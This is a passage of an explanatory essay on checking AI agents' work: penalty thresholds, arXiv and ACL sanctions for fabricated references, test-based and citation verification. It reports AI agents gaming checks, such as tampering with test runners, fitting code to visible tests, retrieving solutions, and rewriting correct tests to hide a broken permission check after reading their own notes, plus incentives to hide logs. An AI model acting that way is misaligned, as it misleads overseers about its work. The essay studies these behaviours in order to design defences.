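> *t* = *H*/(*H* + *B*)

A penalty of three points fits a claim that would do three times as much harm if wrong as it would do good if right. A suggested variable name might have a threshold near zero, because a bad one does almost no harm. If deleting the old database too early would do 99 times as much harm as deleting it on time would do good, the threshold should be 0.99.

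Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They would settle for somewhat arbitrary or even random thresholds, as long as the instructions state them. That is reasonable for a public benchmark, whose designers can't know how anyone will use the answers. A company knows much more about the harm its own agents' mistakes would cause, and even penalties based on three rough levels of harm would be better than one penalty for everything.

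The threshold rule assumes that the scorer catches every wrong answer. If the scorer catches only a fraction *d* and the rest earn a full point, the penalty for a wrong answer has to grow to

> *L* = (*t*/(1 − *t*) + 1 − *d*)/*d*

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 when *d* is 1, 4 when *d* is 0.8, and 19 when *d* is 0.2. If a generator assigns almost no probability to its answer being right, *t* is effectively zero, and the formula reduces to the deterrence formula with *g* = 1.

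#### Whether models follow the threshold

A model may not apply a rule even when the rule is stated. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. In Moon's version of the rule, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns *t*, which gives the same break-even point.

With a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average, and all 12 scored worse than if they had declined every one. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had little effect. It changed the share by less than one percentage point with the added line and slightly lowered it without the line.

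Moon also tried having a program, rather than the model, decide whether to release an answer. The program asked the model whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a calibrated probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. It released 46% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The program clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but the result at 0.75 was inconclusive. The conversion also has to fit the questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the program did worse at 0.75 than declining every question.

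The largest of Moon's models had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the best current models have. According to Moon, four frontier models in an earlier case study did decline more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored lower than they would have by always declining. For now, it seems safer to apply the threshold in code, calibrated on the kind of work in question, than to put it in the prompt and assume the model follows it.

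### Keeping the honest way out cheap

The deterrence formula treats an honest admission as free. If admitting failure costs the generator *c*, honesty pays only if

> *L* > (*g*(1 − *d*) + *c*)/*d*

With *d* = 0.2 and a penalty of half of *g* for admitting failure, the necessary loss rises from 4*g* to 6.5*g*. If admitting failure brings the same penalty as getting caught, the generator should never admit it, because a failure it doesn't admit may go undetected.

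Heavier penalties can make this worse by increasing the gain from concealment. The expected result of a false claim can also be written as *g* − *d*(*g* + *L*), so lowering *d* gains the generator more when *L* is larger. If it can lower *d* from 0.8 to 0.2 by deleting a log or writing a vaguer report, it gains 0.6(*g* + *L*). This is another reason to keep the record out of the generator's reach before raising any penalty.

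Giving models an easy alternative to answering seems to work for some of them, as the option to flag a faulty task did for GPT-5 and o3 in ImpossibleBench. Moon cites work by Zong and colleagues in which models' decisions to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors.

Institutions can do the same for people. When heavy reviewing duties led some researchers to consider withdrawing their papers in May 2026, ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) waived the usual withdrawal penalty for that round and allowed the papers back in the next one. (ACL Rolling Review handles reviewing for the Association for Computational Linguistics.)

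A model may also use the option to abstain too often. Given the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, one of Moon's models declined 483 of 500 questions, although it got 32% of those right when it had to answer. An agent that reports every difficult task as impossible is honest in a way, but it isn't much use. So admitting failure should be penalized far less than making a false claim and rewarded clearly less than finishing the work.

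### Penalties for authors

#### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, arXiv, a preprint server where many scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted text from a language model without checking it. In the announcement, quoted by 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave examples of such evidence, including references to papers that don't exist, a leftover offer from the chatbot to make changes, and a table with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will post an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm the evidence before any ban, and that authors can appeal.

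Dietterich's justification was that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is partly right, because a fake reference shows that nobody checked the reference list properly, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone checked the rest. But it doesn't show that the paper's other claims are false, so "unverified" would be the accurate label for them.

arXiv had punished authors for misconduct before, but Dietterich told Nature that until recently it had no standard sanctions for careless use of AI, and that it was now publicising them as a deterrent. However, Tay notes that the announcement was a series of posts on the social network X, not a formal page on arXiv's site. Sanctions can't deter authors who haven't heard of them, and some of the details only came out later.

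Researchers raised several objections. Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the economist James Miller, who asked what happens when an author can't verify a citation because only a co-author knows the language or field. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed, but would let a collaboration of thousands find and punish the person at fault. That exception doesn't help Miller's author in a team of three. Joint responsibility gives each author a reason to ask whether someone has checked the references, but it can also punish a person who asked and got a false answer.

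Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher, thought a permanent consequence for one careless slip was absurd. Dietterich's announcement gave no end date for the peer-review condition, so it was natural to read it as permanent. Sigurðsson answered most of the objection only two months after the argument started, by explaining that the condition applies in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three accepted papers.

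Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, objected that banned researchers will simply post elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to host their work, and that platforms should cooperate. He's right about arXiv's own standards, but the ban will do less for the scientific literature as a whole if those researchers post elsewhere.

The most serious objection is that such rules are hard to enforce. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson cited an estimate that authors will post thousands of manuscripts with fake references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. Richardson argued that authors have little reason to stop if staff pursue only a few cases.

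The ban is probably better at making ordinary researchers careful than at stopping fraud. If arXiv caught one offender in fifty, the loss from a ban would have to be more than 49 times the gain from offending to deter someone. An honest but hurried researcher might save an hour on checking references, and could easily lose more than 49 hours from a year without arXiv. A paper mill, a company that sells authorship of papers, gains a sale, while the ban falls on its customer. However, the integrity researcher Anna Abalkina welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills.

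The workload has kept growing. The Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports that authors posted 40,000 papers in September, compared with about 30,000 a month from March to July. From October 1, arXiv limited each author to two papers a month to protect its nearly 300 volunteer moderators. It still received 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These totals don't show whether the ban works, because they don't separate checked papers from unchecked ones. The cap applies to careful and careless authors alike, and Sigurðsson admitted that it delays good papers.

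#### ACL's rejection of accepted papers

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs a leading conference on language processing, penalised papers rather than their authors. ACL (2026) reported finding references to non-existent work in over 100 papers it had already accepted for that year's conference. An automated system flagged suspicious references, and senior organisers confirmed by hand that the cited works did not exist. The organisers then rejected the papers, whether a person or a language model had invented the references.

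Some authors had probably booked their travel, and the statement expresses regret about this and about the reviewers' wasted time. Such pressures make it hard to decide on a penalty after seeing the result. ACL already had an ethics policy, and reviewers had got earlier submissions rejected for the same fault, so the organisers didn't have to invent a rule for papers they had just praised.

They seem to have been less prepared for what would happen after rejection. The original statement did not include a way to resubmit the rejected papers. According to an update, ACL's executive later decided that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process. This limits the loss to some months' delay and a missed conference appearance, which seems proportionate for work that reviewers had judged good apart from its references. Still, the rule should have been in the policy beforehand, where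 authors could read it.

Some would prefer a lighter response, since a fake reference doesn't always affect a paper's results. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) replies that this argument signals tolerance for some invented evidence and tempts authors to keep risking it. That is a fair account of the incentives, but a correction would also remove the false reference. Rejecting the whole paper is easiest to defend when the check comes early, before anyone has spent much time on the rest.

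### Reward as a consequence

When developers use checks to train a model, the consequence reaches the generator automatically, perhaps millions of times.

Confidence thresholds can become part of such a reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model give a confidence *p* with each answer and, in effect, averages its threshold score over many values of *t*. One version of the resulting reward is

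> *R* = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports a confidence of 0.7, it expects a reward of 0.49. Claiming certainty lowers this to 0.40, and reporting 0.5 lowers it to 0.45. The model does best by being right as often as possible and then reporting its true confidence.

Most coding agents get a cruder reward, which depends only on whether their work passes the tests. *The Verification Horizon* describes what happened when the Qwen Team trained a model in this way on real software bugs. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and blocked network access where a task didn't need it. It then examined which shortcuts went together with success:

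| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Agents that tampered passed less often, perhaps because the protections worked or because agents tampered mainly when they were stuck. But agents that retrieved the solution passed more often than average, so a reward based only on passing would tend to encourage retrieval.

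The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits, and lowers the reward when it finds a known shortcut. The table compares training with and without it, averaged over three benchmarks. The last row adds the first two:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
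| Passed with a shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

With the monitor, passes without a flagged shortcut rose by 20 points, but total passes fell by almost eight points, so the model would look worse judged by the tests alone. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising during training while the model's clean performance fell sharply towards the end, and a developer watching only the pass rate would have missed the decline.

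The gain may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the same monitor assigned the penalties and classified passes as clean. A model can lower its flagged rate by working honestly or by finding shortcuts the monitor misses. Only a separate review of the unflagged passes, preferably by people or a different monitor, could show how much of each happened.

A similar problem appeared when the team trained models to build web pages. Judges that scored the source code or fixed screenshots rewarded long code, so the models learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that scored recordings of a program clicking through the finished page did not have this effect.

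A fixed check can also reject good work. Some of the team's training tasks had tests that required solutions to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original program, so correct solutions failed and training discouraged them. Other tasks had instructions too vague for anyone to follow. Removing such tasks improved the trained model's results on two of three benchmarks and left them about the same on the third.

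The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. Its procedure allows for this while still deciding on consequences in advance. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts in recent attempts, and the updated monitor takes effect in the next round.

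## Worked example: a code change checked by tests

Suppose a booking program has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text such as "2026-12-05" into a date. The program's owner asks a coding agent to make the function also accept ISO week dates, which name a day by year, week and weekday. Monday is day 1, so 2026-W49-6 is the Saturday of week 49, or 5 December 2026. The agent later reports that "the date parser now accepts ISO week dates such as 2026-W49-6, and every date it accepted before gives the same result".

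The old function is very short:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    year, month, day = text.split("-")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

It splits the text at the hyphens and converts the pieces to numbers, so it accepts more formats than its owner may remember. It accepts 2026-12-5, without the leading zero, and even "2026 - 12 - 5", because Python ignores spaces around a number. "Every date it accepted before" includes these, even if no one meant to allow them.

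### Filling in the form

The report makes one claim about week dates and one about old dates. In the form below, merging means adding the change to the main version of the program.

| Part | Week dates | Old dates |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For every day from 1900 to 2100, the submitted parser turns that day's ISO week date into that day | For every day from 1900 to 2100, written as year-month-day with or without leading zeros or spaces, the submitted parser returns what the old one returned |
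| Evidence | The submitted file, copied out after the agent stops | The same file, and the old version from the project's history |
| Test | `test_week_dates`, which the verifier runs. A wrong date or an error means "violated". If the test can't start, the check is inconclusive | `test_old_dates`, with the same rules |
| Consequence | If violated, no merge, and the agent gets the witness and up to two more attempts. If inconclusive, one rerun, then a person investigates | The same. Nobody may excuse a failure because "no one writes dates like that" unless the owner first agrees to drop that format |

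The test for week dates, with the set-up that both tests share, is:

```python
from datetime import date
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
from dates import parse_date
from old_dates import parse_date as old_parse_date

days = st.dates(date(1900, 1, 1), date(2100, 12, 31))
forms = st.sampled_from(["{}-{}-{}", "{}-{:02}-{:02}", "{} - {} - {}"])

@given(days)
def test_week_dates(day):
    year, week, weekday = day.isocalendar()
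    assert parse_date(f"{year}-W{week:02}-{weekday}") == day
```

The test for old dates is:

```python
@given(days, forms)
def test_old_dates(day, form):
    text = form.format(day.year, day.month, day.day)
    assert parse_date(text) == old_parse_date(text)
```

Both tests use Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, the method QuickCheck introduced. The `@given` line supplies random inputs, 100 by default, and the test fails if the statement after `assert` is false for any of them. `test_week_dates` uses Python to convert a random day to a week date, then checks that the parser converts it back to the same day. `test_old_dates` compares the two versions of the parser, so nobody has to supply the right answers.

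Feeding `test_old_dates` completely random text would be a mistake. Almost none of it would be a date, so the test would compare hardly anything and still pass.

### Before the agent starts

The owner also writes a few examples that the agent may see. The owner should base them on the request, because a test based on the finished code can repeat the code's mistakes.

```python
def test_examples():
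    assert parse_date("2024-W10-3") == date(2024, 3, 6)
    assert parse_date("2025-W01-1") == date(2024, 12, 30)
    assert parse_date("2026-W49-6") == date(2026, 12, 5)
```

In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests for a bug report and must list its evidence for the expected behaviour, the interpretations it rejected, and the tempting details it chose not to test. For the parser, the evidence is the word "ISO" in the request. The agent might reject the American custom of starting weeks on Sunday, and it might leave the wording of error messages untested.

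The next step is to run everything on the old code. The examples and `test_week_dates` must fail, while `test_old_dates` must pass, since it is still comparing the old parser with itself. SWE-bench, the collection of real software bugs, sorts its tests the same way. Its "fail to pass" tests check that the bug is gone, and its "pass to pass" tests check that everything else still works.

The reason for the failure matters too. The old parser should fail because it can't turn "W49" into a number. A test with a misspelt file name would also fail, but that failure would show nothing about the parser.

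Agents seldom take this step unless told to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined successful SWE-bench fixes by 18 models. Of 5,439 fixes that included test edits, only 8.7% had a record of a test failing before the fix and passing after it. Many of the tests in the other fixes may be fine, but nobody has seen them fail. In 52% of the 5,439 fixes, the agent wrote all its tests after finishing the code the task needed. A test went from failing to passing in 38% of GPT-6 Astra's fixes and in none of Claude Sonnet 5.5's.

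### After the agent stops

The agent works with read-only copies of the visible examples, while the generated tests stay where it can't read them. When the agent stops, the verifier copies out the agent's work, restores the original tests and runs everything in a clean environment.

It makes sense to run the old parser once more in the test environment. If `test_week_dates` passes on the old code, the environment is probably loading the wrong file, and the check is inconclusive whether or not the new code passes.

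The verifier also compares the changed files with the permitted ones. For this task only `dates.py` may change, and a change to any other file goes to a person.

A permitted file can still contain changes that nobody asked for. Goel and colleagues looked for these by undoing each block of an agent's fix separately and rerunning the benchmark's tests. On average, 11% of the blocks could each be undone without making a test fail. Of those the researchers could examine, 89% changed what the program did. But in about a third of the examined blocks, the developers' own fix behaved the same way, so the tests had missed something useful. It is therefore worth reading a block before deleting it, even if the tests pass without it.

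### A wrong solution that passes the visible examples

Suppose the agent submits this:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    if "W" in text:
        year, week, day = text.replace("W", "").split("-")
        new_year = date(int(year), 1, 1)
        week_one = new_year - timedelta(days=new_year.weekday())
        return week_one + timedelta(weeks=int(week) - 1, days=int(day) - 1)
    year, month, day = text.split("-")
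    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

The code looks sensible and doesn't special-case anything, but it wrongly treats the week containing 1 January as week 1. In the ISO calendar, week 1 is the first week with a Thursday in the new year, according to the documentation of Python's *datetime* module.

The two rules agree whenever 1 January falls between Monday and Thursday, as it did in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so all three visible examples pass. When 1 January falls on a Friday, Saturday or Sunday, every week date in that year comes out seven days early. This happens in 43% of years, next in 2027. An owner who tried the new feature on current dates in December 2026 would see correct results, and the errors would start in January.

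`test_week_dates` catches the mistake almost immediately. Hypothesis simplifies a failing input before reporting it, and the simplest date it knows is 1 January 2000, so that would be the witness:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Week dates | Violated: "1999-W52-6" gives 25 December 1999 instead of 1 January 2000 |
| Old dates | Holds |
| Changed files | Only `dates.py`, as permitted |
| Consequence | No merge. The agent gets the witness and has two attempts left |

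A hundred random dates are enough to catch a mistake that affects 43% of years, but they can miss a rarer one. For example, a parser that rejected week 53, which only some ISO years have, would be wrong on about one day in 290. If the dates were drawn uniformly, 100 of them would miss this fault 71% of the time.

The range from 1900 to 2100 contains only 73,414 days, and a computer can check them all in about a second. With three ways of writing each day, the old-dates claim needs 220,242 comparisons, which is also practical. Random testing is for sets too large to check in full, so the final verdict here should come from a plain loop over every case. The loop also makes it safe to give the agent the witness, because if the agent special-cased 1 January 2000, all the other wrong dates would still fail.

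Another possible change is to replace the whole function with `date.fromisoformat(text)`, which has accepted week dates since Python 3.11. This satisfies the week-dates claim in one line but fails `test_old_dates` because it rejects "2000-1-1". It would have passed if the tests had used only zero-padded dates.

Once a solution passes, its tests should stay in use. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), agents made three changes in a row, each building on the agents' earlier work, with the tests of earlier tasks hidden. At most 24% of these sequences kept passing all the tests through all three changes. The paper recommends running the tests of earlier tasks after every change. For the parser, this means the next agent to edit it also has to keep week dates working.

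### Breaking the code to test the test

A pass means little unless the test would have failed on bad code. Running it on the old parser shows only that it fails when the feature is missing. *Mutation testing* goes further by breaking working code on purpose, one small change at a time, and checking whether the tests fail on each altered version, called a *mutant*. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) calls these breaks "falsification tests" of the tests themselves and describes them as especially important when a single agent writes both the code and its tests.

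Here is a correct parser to break. It uses `fromisocalendar`, which Python provides for turning a year, week and weekday into a date:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    match = re.fullmatch(r"(\d{4})-W(\d{2})-(\d)", text)
    if match:
        return date.fromisocalendar(*map(int, match.groups()))
    year, month, day = text.split("-")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

| Deliberate break | Visible examples | Generated tests |
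|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the week number | Fail | Fail |
| Count from the week containing 1 January | Pass | Fail |
| Use `fromisoformat` for year-month-day dates | Pass | Fail |
| Replace `fullmatch` with `match`, which ignores anything after the weekday | Pass | Pass |

The last mutant would read the typing error "2026-W49-65" as 5 December, and no test fails. Neither of the two existing claims covers text that the parser should reject, so better inputs for them wouldn't help. The owner needs a third claim, that the new parser rejects everything the old one rejected except valid week dates.

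Accepting more input can also break other guarantees. Python's *Expand fromisoformat to include most of ISO-8601* added week dates to the formats that `fromisoformat` accepts. This required deleting a line from the documentation that called `fromisoformat` the inverse of `isoformat`, because a date read from the week format would be written back in the ordinary format.

Some surviving mutants are harmless. If the pattern allowed only the digits 1 to 7 for the weekday, the parser would behave exactly as before, because `fromisocalendar` already rejects 8. Nobody has found a general way to remove such *equivalent* mutants automatically, so a person may have to look through the survivors.

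Programs such as mutmut generate mutants by fixed rules, for example by changing < to <=. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) prefers this to having a model invent the faults, because it keeps the faults independent of the models under test. But no such rule would produce the mistake about 1 January, which came from misunderstanding the calendar. A test suite based on the same misunderstanding can catch every mechanical mutant and still miss that mistake.

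Goel and colleagues used mutmut to put 1,962 small faults into code that agents had written for SWE-bench. The benchmark's own tests caught 77% of them, the tests that agents had added caught 68%, and the older tests in the same files caught 46%. The agents' tests also caught some faults that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total. An agent's tests are therefore worth keeping as suggestions, though they shouldn't decide whether its own work passes. Agents seem to do worse when they write tests from a specification alone. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), most of their tests were valid but caught only 38% to 56% of the planted faults.

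### When the test is wrong and the agent is right

Suppose the owner had added an example for the coming year and had made the same mistake about week 1:

```python
assert parse_date("2027-W01-1") == date(2026, 12, 28)
```

The right answer is 4 January 2027, so a correct parser fails. No parser can satisfy both this line and `test_week_dates`, so the owner has accidentally set an impossible task like those in ImpossibleBench.

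The agent should leave the test alone, submit the correct parser and report the conflict. That report is a claim about the test, so it needs evidence from outside the agent's code. The ISO definition of week 1 would be enough, as would the result of `date.fromisoformat("2027-W01-1")`, which the owner could have checked before the agent started.

Someone other than the agent then decides whether the test is wrong. If it is, they correct it in a separate change that contains no program code, and the run starts again from the old parser. They keep the changes separate because a reviewer who receives new code together with a new test that it passes can't easily tell whether the agent fitted one to the other.

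The requested change can also make old tests wrong. If an existing test requires the parser to reject "2026-W49-6", the owner should remove it before the agent starts. A larger project may have too many such tests to fix by hand. The benchmark *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) makes updating tests a separate task, in which agents may edit test files but not the program. The parser task has the reverse permissions, so in either task the agent cannot change both the program and its tests.

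*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that people who review changes to tests check whether a modified test still contains an assertion. This takes little effort and catches an agent that has emptied a test, but most harmful edits are less obvious.

### Agents that remember repairing tests

Approving a good repair can have a bad effect later if the agent remembers it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten tasks in which a small function was correct and read-only, but its test was out of date, so the correct repair was to update the test. The agents kept notes for future sessions, and one typical note was to treat the read-only code as the "source of truth" and fix the test.

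The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases. Now the read-only function was a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights, and the failing test was correct. The agent should have kept the test and reported the problem. The table shows how often it changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault:

| Model | Without memory | With its own notes |
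|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 36% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 5% |

(A safety filter stopped Fable 5 in 39% of the sessions with notes. Without those, its rate was 9%.)

A single repair session pushed both Sonnet models above 50%. The notes did more harm than full transcripts of the same sessions, which raised the rate for only one of the five Claude models. A likely reason is that the notes turned particular repairs into a general rule.

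In 79% of the Claude models' harmful edits, the agent kept the test and replaced the expected value with the faulty one. In another 20%, it changed the input to one that avoided the fault. No Claude agent with ten sessions of notes deleted an assertion, so the check for deleted assertions would have missed all of these edits. A rewritten test does more damage than a missing one because it will fail when someone repairs the safeguard.

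The notes also raised cheating rates on ImpossibleBench, where the prompt forbids changing the tests. Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's rose only from 18% to 19%. Runs that reached the message limit count as honest in these figures. Among finished runs, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%, so the model may be less resistant than it looks. In one run, Sonnet 5 cited its notes, dismissed the instruction as boilerplate and deleted an assertion.

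Liang and colleagues designed these situations to provoke the failure, and the software loaded the notes automatically each time, so the rates don't show how often this happens in real projects. The effect is still large enough to justify precautions. Restoring the original tests protects the test result whatever the agent remembers. It also seems wise to give test repairs to a separate agent whose notes the coding agent never sees, and to record which test each approval covered and why. Checking the notes for overly broad rules is less reliable, because even notes that seemed narrow led to unsafe actions in the paper's experiments on asking for permission.

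### Comparing an action's purpose with its effect

A list of changed files shows that a test changed, but not why. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to give a reason for every command and choose one of seven types before running it. Three types are read-only, such as collecting information, and the other four allow changes. The system blocks any command without this declaration. It then compares the files before and after the command, and stores the result where the agent can't edit it.

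Suppose the agent working on the parser declares that a command is "collecting information", but the command disables the line about 2027 in the test file. The files show that the declaration was false, so EPISTEME records a contradiction. If the agent instead declares a lasting change and explains that the expected date is wrong, EPISTEME records no contradiction. It still flags the edit because the test file is on a protected list, but it doesn't block the edit. A reviewer can then consider the explanation.

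The researchers tried this on ImpossibleBench's programming puzzles with two open models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3. The agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. In 44 of the 49, the agent's stated reasons revealed the cheating. One agent wrote that it was adding a table of expected values "to pass the unit tests". Comparing declared types with effects revealed only three of the cheats, all of which were already evident from the stated reasons.

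The comparison found so few partly because agents usually changed code with a separate editing tool. EPISTEME fills in the type itself for that tool, so there is no declaration from the agent to contradict. Special-casing is also hard to catch this way, because the agent said it would write code and did so.

So most of the benefit came from asking for reasons, as it did when Ghosh asked Claude models for a final report. That benefit depends on the agent being candid, and neither experiment gave the models much cause to hide anything. It also depends on someone reading the reasons. The two raters in this study looked only at runs that had already turned out to be cheating, and the paper doesn't measure how well a reviewer would find the incriminating actions among the about 7,000 in all 400 runs. Three of the five cheats that escaped detection were edits to test files with an uninformative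 reason, and a plain comparison of changed files would have found those.

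## Worked example: a citation checked against its primary source

A program could decide both claims about `parse_date`. Citations are harder to check because a person or a model has to read a passage and judge whether it supports a sentence. But programs can do much of the work that comes before that final judgment.

Suppose an AI research tool writes, "A 2026 audit found 146,932 fake citations in papers published in 2025." As its source it gives Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a paper from May about references to works that don't exist. This citation could go wrong in several ways, so the check has five stages:

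| Stage | Claim | Evidence and test | Consequence if violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | The cited work exists | The verifier finds the work itself, or a publisher's or archive's record of it. A page that only mentions the title doesn't count | Remove the reference, and check all the others in the same text |
| 2. Description | The reference describes that work | The title, authors, year and identifier match the record | Correct the reference if it fits only one work. Otherwise remove it |
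| 3. Origin | The work is the primary source, in its current version | Its authors produced the finding themselves, and a search turns up no later version, correction or retraction | Switch to the right document and start again |
| 4. Passage | The work contains the passage that the sentence relies on | The verifier copies out the exact words and notes where they are | Mark the sentence unsupported |
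| 5. Support | The passage supports the whole sentence | Each part of the sentence agrees with the passage, and with anything elsewhere in the work that qualifies it | Rewrite the sentence and repeat stages 4 and 5, or delete it |

If a stage is inconclusive, the sentence may stay only with the label "unverified", and a person follows it up.

### The first four stages

A search for the title finds the full text on the preprint server arXiv, so the work exists. Its title, authors and date match the reference, so the citation also passes the second stage.

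If a reference includes an identifier, the verifier should follow it and compare the title it leads to with the one cited, because a working identifier proves little by itself. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a 2025 study, GPT-4o supplied DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) for 33 references it had invented, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated papers. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent that reported the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine roughly correctly but attached the identifier of an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

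Many faulty references can be repaired. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CITEANCHOR*, examined 423 faulty references from real papers and traced 252 of them to a real work. In 185 of those, only the authors' names were wrong.

The tool's sentence also passes the third stage, because Zhao and colleagues collected the data and made the estimate themselves. A news report would have been a poor substitute. The South Korean outlet 머니투데이's *논문인데 검증 없이 AI 답변 활용"…'가짜' 참고문헌 14만건 발견* (2026) reported 146,932 as the number of fake citations found for 2025. The tool's sentence would have passed the last two stages if the verifier had used this article as the source. The article also gives the rate for SSRN, a server for social-science papers, as 1.19%, but the paper gives 1.91%. Researchers also make such mistakes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, present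 the paper's rates for August 2025 as rates for the whole year.

More than one copy of the paper exists. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) cites a copy dated 7 June on Research Square, another preprint server. preLights, a site that highlights preprints, still featured the paper in November on its page *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which suggests that no journal version had replaced it by then. The reference should therefore specify the version, here the arXiv one from May. The last two stages have to be repeated for any later version.

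In the fourth stage, the verifier finds the number 146,932 in three places. The abstract calls it "a conservative estimate", and the discussion says much the same. Only the results section explains that it is partly a projection. The verifier should collect every passage in which the number appears, because it would miss this explanation if it stopped at the first match.

### What the number counts

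To judge support, the verifier has to know how Zhao and colleagues arrived at the number. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 onwards. The papers came from arXiv, SSRN, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. They then tried to match each reference to a real work:

1. A program looked up the titles in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of research, and found 95.1% of them.
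2. A language model removed entries that didn't look like academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search reduced this to 1.54%.
3. The researchers looked for the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if the work had a clear record there, or if several papers consistently cited the same title.

An unmatched reference isn't necessarily a fake one, because some real works are in none of these databases and programs sometimes misread a title. But the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier share as ordinary error and the excess above it as the work of language models. They used a regression, but the idea is simple:

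> invented references in a month ≈ references that month × (unmatched share that month − baseline share)

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. It totaled 12,738 references that month across the four collections. Assuming the trends continued until December, the researchers estimated 146,932 for the year.

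Nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined only one paper in ten. At a rate of 0.27%, that sample would contain about a tenth of the 8,140 references they report, so they must have scaled up the sample's count.

### Why the sentence fails the last stage

| Part of the sentence | What the paper reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "A 2026 audit" | An audit from May 2026 | Agrees |
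| "146,932" | The same number | Agrees |
| "found ... fake citations" | An estimated excess of unmatched references over a baseline | Disagrees |
| "in papers published in 2025" | Papers in four collections, three of them preprint servers, with the last months of the year projected | Disagrees |

Zhao and colleagues say they use "hallucinated citations" to mean this excess "rather than classifications of individual references". So nobody could produce a list of 146,932 fakes, although the word "found" suggests that one exists.

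A program that only compared numbers would have accepted the sentence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a similar fault in papers written by AI agents. After adjusting for how they had chosen their samples, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values with the wrong description.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, has a checker rule that would catch the problem. The checker must preserve every condition, date, denominator and qualification, and mark support as partial if a source supports only one component of a claim. Readers will assume that the source supports the whole sentence, so partial support should count as a failure here.

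*CompareDR* also calls for two separate verdicts, one on whether the cited source supports the claim and one on whether any of the evidence does. Support from other sources doesn't count toward the first verdict. If a different study had identified 146,932 fakes one by one, the tool's sentence could be true, but its citation would still be wrong. A failed citation doesn't make the sentence false, because a source can omit a claim without contradicting it.

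A version that passes is:

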